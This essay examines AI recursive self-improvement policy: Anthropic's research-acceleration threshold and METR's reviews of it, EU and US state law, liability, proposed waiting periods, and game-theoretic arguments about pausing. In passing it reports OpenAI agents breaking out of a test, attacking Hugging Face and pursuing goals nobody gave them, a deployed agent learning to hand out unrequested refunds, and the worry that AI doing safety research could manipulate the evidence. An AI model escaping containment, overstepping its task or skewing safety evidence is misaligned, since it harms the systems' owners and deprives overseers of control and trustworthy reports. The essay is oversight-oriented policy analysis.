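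Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some of the gaps because the next report should account for any important new scaffold. But large improvements can happen faster than that. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on software repairs from 20% to 50% in two weeks without changing any weights, and a similar jump inside Anthropic wouldn't by itself require a new analysis before the next report.

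An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to covering such changes. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. The interval had originally been three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. More frequent reports could easily be worse for the same reason. With less work, developers could instead keep the long reports on their current schedule and rerun a few tests whenever a scaffold produces a large gain.

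The rule on internal models matters more for self-improvement than the rule on releases, because a model can work on its successor without being released. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had a model called "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. A policy limited to public models would not have covered it. Anthropic also promises that its risk reports will cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. However, the 30-day deadline for a separate analysis runs from when Anthropic determines that the risks have grown, not from when the model starts work.

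### METR's objections to the February report

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument with access to some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

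Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscounted answer probably mattered less than the sample size. If all 16 people in a survey say that a model can't do a researcher's job, the share of all staff who would disagree could still be as high as 17%. If one of the 16 never answered, that limit rises only to 18%. A survey this small can't rule out that a sizeable minority of researchers see something the others have missed.

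METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could do the research alone. By the autumn, METR and Anthropic were trying to measure this kind of speedup.

METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of what had happened since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. Such evidence is reasonable for an old model but isn't available when a new one is first used. METR therefore recommended that Anthropic report other indicators that would give earlier warning. In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipated corrections by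 Anthropic, METR still judged the conclusion inadequately supported.

### "Not yet" in August, "imminently" in November

Anthropic clarified the threshold's wording in April, after readers found the February version unclear. It revised the text again in July to specify what happens if AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI tools doubled it, models would improve at the old pace and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown might continue to cancel out the speed-up, whereas the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". Anthropic concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

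The distinction makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because staff in this example would already depend on AI for half their progress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes its models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. According to Axios, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the research threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

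There was good reason to think the models couldn't yet replace Anthropic's researchers. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, METR also relied on background evidence for this judgement.

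The dispute was about the speed-up from AI. The public report gave it only as below 2. According to Brinsa, the private report put it just below 2, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR had calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR had a point, because readers who saw only "not yet" would have thought Anthropic was much further from its threshold than the estimate suggests. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the standard error is 0.3, which is close to what METR's published interval implies, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. But a speed-up of more than 2 from AI would not have been enough by itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was comparing its research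 with how fast it would go without AI. The threshold also requires models to improve twice as fast as in their fastest earlier stretch.

In early November, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned share offering, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted by Cotra. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch its current models had not crossed the threshold. The August and November statements are compatible because the company's models improved between them. The statements were also written for different readers. A company that leaves a risk out of a share offering can face lawsuits if the risk materialises, so it has reason to mention events it considers only possible.

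Three days after Hunt's report, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two views are compatible because METR calls this an early warning threshold, which models are supposed to cross before the danger is high.

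A day later, Cotra went further, concluding from METR's findings for October and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The findings partly support her conclusion, since METR measured progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. However, METR compared current progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier stretch. If progress in that stretch was 20% faster than in the period as a whole, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The ratio of current progress to progress without AI may also be below 2, since Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

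Cotra's summary of the threshold also leaves out the condition that the trend, if it continued, should bring even greater acceleration. She argues elsewhere in the essay that the gains could compound very quickly, and METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But if Anthropic's models began improving faster because of a delayed benefit from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, they could improve at double the old rate for years without meeting this condition. On the public evidence, METR's "plausible" is easier to defend than Cotra's stronger claim. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, which could support either view.

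### What crossing the threshold would change

Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company distinguishes between what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are demanding. A developer with such models should make a strong argument that:

- even users with the backing of a powerful state would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through its products or by stealing the weights;
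- malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause one either;
- the models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

On the last claim, Anthropic warns that AI systems may by this stage have done much of the research behind the safety argument, so a developer has to consider whether the systems manipulated the evidence.

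Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these standards alone. Its own plans are to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and have an internal team that is better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It had already launched the security projects by April. These measures are useful, but they mostly continue existing work, and it would be hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed.

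Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a model above the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither situation seems likely soon. OpenAI's best model is close to Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find, even though Google's steady trend might suggest that only Anthropic is accelerating. Outside these cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

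According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped this commitment in February, saying that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

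The argument is sound if a pause by one company wouldn't slow the others. But every developer can make the same argument, so policies based on it will restrain nobody unless something makes them all act together. Anthropic has a more straightforward reason for avoiding fixed lists of safeguards. It found that specifying controls for future models in advance was too rigid, so it now asks what a developer should be able to show instead. This lets the company use better methods as they appear, but leaves more to its own judgement.

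### The company as its own judge

Anthropic's internal experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

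Anthropic's duty to arrange a full external review depends partly on its own judgment. The duty applies only if a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is above the research threshold. If it concludes that no model is above the threshold, it doesn't have to arrange a review, even though that conclusion most needs checking. The Trust can demand a review anyway, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for August. Anthropic still gave METR the private report and a great deal of other data, much more than its policy required, but a future management could decline to do this without breaking the company's promises.

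OpenAI also relies on an internal group of leaders to recommend safeguards. The critique of its self-improvement threshold points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. The company's interpretation of its thresholds can be just as contentious after a visible incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) then reported that some experts thought the company had passed its Critical level for cybersecurity, although it was treating its newest model as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

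OpenAI later announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its framework. "Cannot rule out" is a much better standard for an uncertain measurement, because doubt leads to caution. Anthropic adopted a similar standard in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that its models were far enough from a threshold. Its current research threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that its models have crossed it. METR's finding that this was plausible would meet OpenAI's standard, but it doesn't trigger Anthropic's duty to arrange a review.

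With a standard error of 0.3, a company that waited until its best estimate reached the threshold of 2 would have a 50% chance of already being past it. To limit that chance to 10%, the company would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.6.

Measuring a rate of progress also takes time. If the rate doubled overnight and a company averaged it over the past 12 months, the measured rate would be only 1.5 times the old one after six months and would take a year to double. By then, the company's models would have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Reviews also take time. METR's verdict on the models of July 15 came 113 days later, long enough at the doubled rate for more than seven months' worth of progress at the old one.

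Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a plan to succeed by having AI build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors may therefore welcome news that the threshold is close, but declaring it crossed could oblige the company to accept outside review. Saying "imminently" suits the company on both counts, though it may also honestly describe an estimate just below 2.

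### Why Anthropic withholds evidence

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a risk report to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property or people's privacy, or avoid helping anyone cause harm. It must disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if the public version is misleading. Before July, the full text went to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the evidence was highly sensitive.

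Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing a way to accelerate AI research could cause the acceleration the policy is meant to guard against. The reason gets stronger as the threshold gets closer, because the more a company's models speed up its research, the more its methods are worth to competitors and the less it will want to publish. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

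The terms for reviewers have varied. Anthropic could redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For the November work on acceleration, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose where Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. In a formal external review under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

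Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the rate of progress easier to measure. METR had most of the evidence and no financial stake, and it still wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

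## What the law requires and whether to slow self-improvement

Anthropic has rewritten its own policy on automated research several times, but a company can't rewrite the laws that Europe, California and New York have passed since 2024. Those laws mostly impose duties when a developer trains or releases a model, though a system that improves itself can change afterwards, sometimes because of what another company did with it.

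### Developer, host and deployer

The developer trains the model and controls its weights. The host runs the model on its computers and passes text in and out. The deployer builds a product around the model by adding memory, tools and instructions. One company can fill all three roles, and a person who downloads an open model onto a home computer is both host and deployer.

Suppose a shop rents a model to answer its customers and lets the agent keep notes on what earns good ratings. After a few months, the agent has learned from its notes to give refunds nobody asked for, as in Shao and colleagues' tests. The developer never sees the notes. The host processes them but has no reason to read them, and may have promised not to. Only the shop, as the deployer, could notice that the agent no longer behaves as it did at launch.

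It seems fair to hold the deployer responsible for notes and scaffolds, and the developer for weights and successor models. The host can at least keep logs and shut a system down. Responsibility is less clear when the developer sells an agent designed to rewrite its own tools, because the developer built that ability and the deployer turned it on.

### The EU's rules for models

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the European market. Every provider must document its model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves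 or train other models among the risks to consider. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act has no category for hosts. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the modification would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

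Adding a new scaffold or memory uses no training computation, so it can't meet this test, however much it changes what the system can do. Self-training would rarely meet it either. A company that retrained a model every night with 1% of the original training computation would pass one third of that amount on the 34th night, and only if the Commission counted all those nights as one modification.

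The current test counts operations, which is crude, but a firm can do it in an afternoon. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could replace it with one based on capability. That would catch more of the changes that matter, but every small firm with a note-taking agent would then have to measure how capable its agent had become.

The original provider's duties fill part of the gap, because they last for the model's whole life. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, also calls for an updated safety report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more computation when it runs. This works well when the developer supplies the tools, but the developer may never find out about tools that a deployer's agent writes for itself.

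The Act takes a different approach to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, although those rules take effect later. A provider can describe in advance how its system may change as it learns, and changes within that description need no new assessment. An unplanned change that affects compliance does need one, and a deployer that makes such a change can become the system's provider. This approach suits self-improving agents much better than counting operations, because someone has to set limits on what the system may change, but AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

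### Whether EU law reaches the laboratory

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exclusion became a practical issue after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argued that, because of the exclusion, the Act did not cover such testing. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

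The lawyers' reading is the most natural, but there are two good arguments against it. First, providers of models with systemic risk must deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would mean little if development were always exempt. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat everything from the start of the main training run as part of one model's life, so a test of an updated version of a model already on sale may not count as research before release. Neither argument works as well for an entirely new model. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials and is hard to apply to agents that broke out of a laboratory. Breaking into another company's computers can still be illegal under other laws.

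The Act is even harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale. According to its preamble, the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights aren't affected. A developer could argue that this describes an unreleased model working on its successor. The Commission could reply that a model that builds the company's next product is essential to that product. The Act would clearly cover the successor once it went on sale, but by then the earlier model would have finished working on it.

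### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

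Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which may matter as much as the official reports when the work is secret. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

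SB 53 therefore covers an unreleased model that is building its successor, if the model is above the threshold. But the public doesn't see the summaries, and the law doesn't limit how fast models may improve or how much research they may do. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so a doubling in the pace of AI research wouldn't qualify by itself.

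Self-improvement could also shrink the law's coverage. If AI researchers found methods three times as efficient, a model with the same abilities would need only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would put it below the threshold. The law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, so lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it.

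New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Lawmakers dropped a provision that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither law imposes any duty on the shop whose agent rewrote its notes.

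### Who pays for harm

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that federal law should let states set stricter rules in most areas. Under this approach, the shop would probably be mostly responsible for its agent, unless the developer knew that the model tended to learn bad lessons and gave no warning. Fault is harder to prove when a system keeps changing, because the version that did the harm may no longer exist. A deployer that saves dated copies of its agent's notes and code will find it much easier to show what happened.

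Liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't depend on fault. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability.

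This is the closest current law comes to directly addressing systems that improve after release. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think this technology needs regulation as well as liability.

### Waiting before a model works on its successor

None of these laws limits how quickly a developer may use one model to build the next, but developers have started to ask for such a limit. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

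Amodei gave two reasons that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI itself was contributing to research. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on goals that nobody gave them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now see in them what can go wrong. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

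*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader control of the pace of progress. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

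A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the old model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets progress back by w(1 − 1/s) days. With s = 1.5, a 14-day wait sets it back by fewer than 5 days. Over six generations of models, the total delay is four weeks, compared with four to six months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

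Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reached similar figures with a much more detailed model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

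These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid some of the delay by making many small upgrades. It's also unclear whether the proposal covers a better scaffold around an old model. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the postponed training run with better methods.

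The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe thing is to stop. The comparison is a little unfair, since a slower driver gets more time to look for the edge. But two weeks per model is far less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The trial may be mainly useful as practice, since Anthropic will find out whether it can keep its best model out of capabilities research and whether anyone can tell such research from safety work.

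Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, the United States would resume only if talks failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. If it takes one or two years, the American lead over China might cover most of it. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than any lead.

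### What a pause would have to verify

In June, Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and that it expected to join if other leading developers verifiably did so. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

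Anthropic doubts that it would be easy to check whether AI developers had paused. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, ordinary businesses use the same chips, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the verification systems and trust behind them took decades to build. One company could pause without waiting for such an agreement, but Anthropic thinks that would mainly change which company was in front.

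How hard an agreement is to enforce depends on what the parties promise. A very large training run needs enormous amounts of electricity and many thousands of chips, which inspectors can look for. Breaking a promise not to use a certain model for research would leave no such trace, so only someone with access to the company's logs could detect it. A promise not to improve scaffolds would be the hardest to enforce, since a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's costs very little compared with a large training run. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be easier to measure than whether a model is safe enough.

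Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem inside companies. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks, and Anthropic has begun working with them voluntarily. With complete records of which model did which work, they could reliably check whether a company observes a waiting period. They can't check a laboratory that won't admit them, which is an obvious difficulty with Chinese developers.

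### When each side starts although both would rather wait

Even without secrecy, two developers might both start a process that neither wants. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) analyses this as a game in which two players can each start recursive self-improvement or wait. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, but each process started does expected damage r to both players. With r = 3/4, the results are as follows.

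| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A: −1/2, B: −1/2 | A: +1/4, B: −3/4 |
| **A waits** | A: −3/4, B: +1/4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by waiting. If B waits, A gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by waiting. Starting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start and each loses 1/2, although neither would lose anything if both waited.

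The trap exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Starting always changes a player's own result by 1 − r, so each player starts if r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than zero if r is above 1/2. If r is below 1/2, both players are better off if both start. If r is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player, so no treaty is needed to prevent it.

A promise to wait isn't enough to escape the dilemma, because each player gains by breaking it (1/4 in the table). The expected penalty for starting has to be larger than that gain. If the penalty wipes out the whole benefit of 1, inspectors have to catch more than a quarter of violations.

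Conitzer then makes the opposite assumption, that a second process adds no risk. This would hold if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With r = 3/2, the table changes.

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A: −1/2, B: −1/2 | A: −1/2, B: −3/2 |
| **A waits** | A: −3/2, B: −1/2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Now A does best by copying B. A should wait if B waits, but if B starts, the danger is already there and A may as well collect the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that might be extremely flammable. Neither would light one if they lived alone, but if one is going to light them anyway, the other gains nothing by going without. He suspects that AI developers could end up in the bad outcome because everyone is used to everyone else pushing ahead.

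This version of the game is easier to fix, because neither player wants to cheat if the other is waiting. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will wait. Starting gives A 1 − r whatever B does, while waiting gives −r(1 − p) on average, so A should wait if p is above 1/r. That threshold is about 67% when r = 3/2 and 10% when r = 10. The more dangerous the players think self-improvement is, the less trust they need in each other, and inspectors could give them that trust even without the power to punish anyone.

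The weak point is that the players may disagree about r. A developer that puts r at 1/4 will start regardless of what the others do. A more worried developer that knows this will also start, even if it puts r at 3/2.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two assumptions. If a second process adds half as much danger as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, players copy each other when r is between 1 and 2, and each should wait even if the other starts when r is above 2. Real companies move more than once and can react to each other. They rarely face a single decision to start, but Conitzer points out that people could create one by agreeing on a clear red line.

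### Full autonomy as the line

Some critics would draw that line at full autonomy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called letting AI improve itself without people "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him saying that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. The story also reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

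This position is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict how fast self-improvement will go. If people have to understand and approve each step, they can stop when something looks wrong. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes what he calls a more grounded view in the same story. For years, developers have used old models to help write the code for new ones, so a ban on all self-improvement would cover ordinary engineering. A ban on full autonomy avoids that problem, but it needs a definition of what people must still do.

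Approval can also become a formality. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who may rarely go against a computer's label of the defendant as high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple program on a familiar question, staff will find it even harder to overrule a very capable AI that recommends its successor. A useful rule would require testing the reviewers, for example by secretly including flawed proposals to see how many they reject.

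The usual answer is to have AI check the successor. Conitzer accepts that AI can help but doubts that people can hand over the job completely, because building the final automated safety researcher would be the last safety work people did. If they got it wrong, they would no longer be involved to correct it.

### Transparency and thresholds

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) expects automation to continue, but probably not in one recognisable event. It expects each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost entirely out of public view. This is a good argument for putting transparency first. A law that applies only once recursive self-improvement "arrives" might never take effect, whereas one that requires regular figures on automated research would be useful from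 the first report. Such figures could also show whether stricter measures are necessary. But transparency alone doesn't slow any laboratory down, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that companies are least willing to publish the most informative figures.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is looking for self-improvement thresholds that depend on the type of system. When it launched the project with an $875,000 grant, it noted that nobody had agreed which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement apart from routine development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This seems the right way to frame the problem, since an agent that edits its notes under a fixed procedure is much less worrying than one that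 trains its successor and chooses the tests. A law could leave note-editing agents alone, require logs and a way to undo changes for agents that rewrite their own code, and require outside review before a model trains a successor.

Agreeing on conditions for the last kind of system will be difficult. At an October event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list what should be in place before anyone went ahead. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes: some a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that acts freely in the physical world, and others one whose ideas people couldn't follow at all. Conditions that suit the first could be useless for the third.

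### Washington and Manchester

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In August, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government would not publish its plan for vetting models before release and that companies could choose whether to take part. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

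Reuters reported in early November that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The best argument for this position is that a strict American law would slow only the developers who obey it and might lock in safety measures that soon prove wrong. In Conitzer's terms, the position makes sense if r is small. If r is larger, it makes sense only if China would start regardless of what the United States did, and offering to negotiate is the easiest way to find out. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

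Britain is trying to start a broader negotiation. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

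The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could reach the two countries that matter most for a slowdown. Its proposed subjects include the disclosure and independent inspection that governments would need to verify a pause. But the plan so far consists of principles, and it will need at least a definition of human control precise enough to determine whether a company meets it. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may be asking other countries to accept limits it hasn't yet imposed on its own developers.
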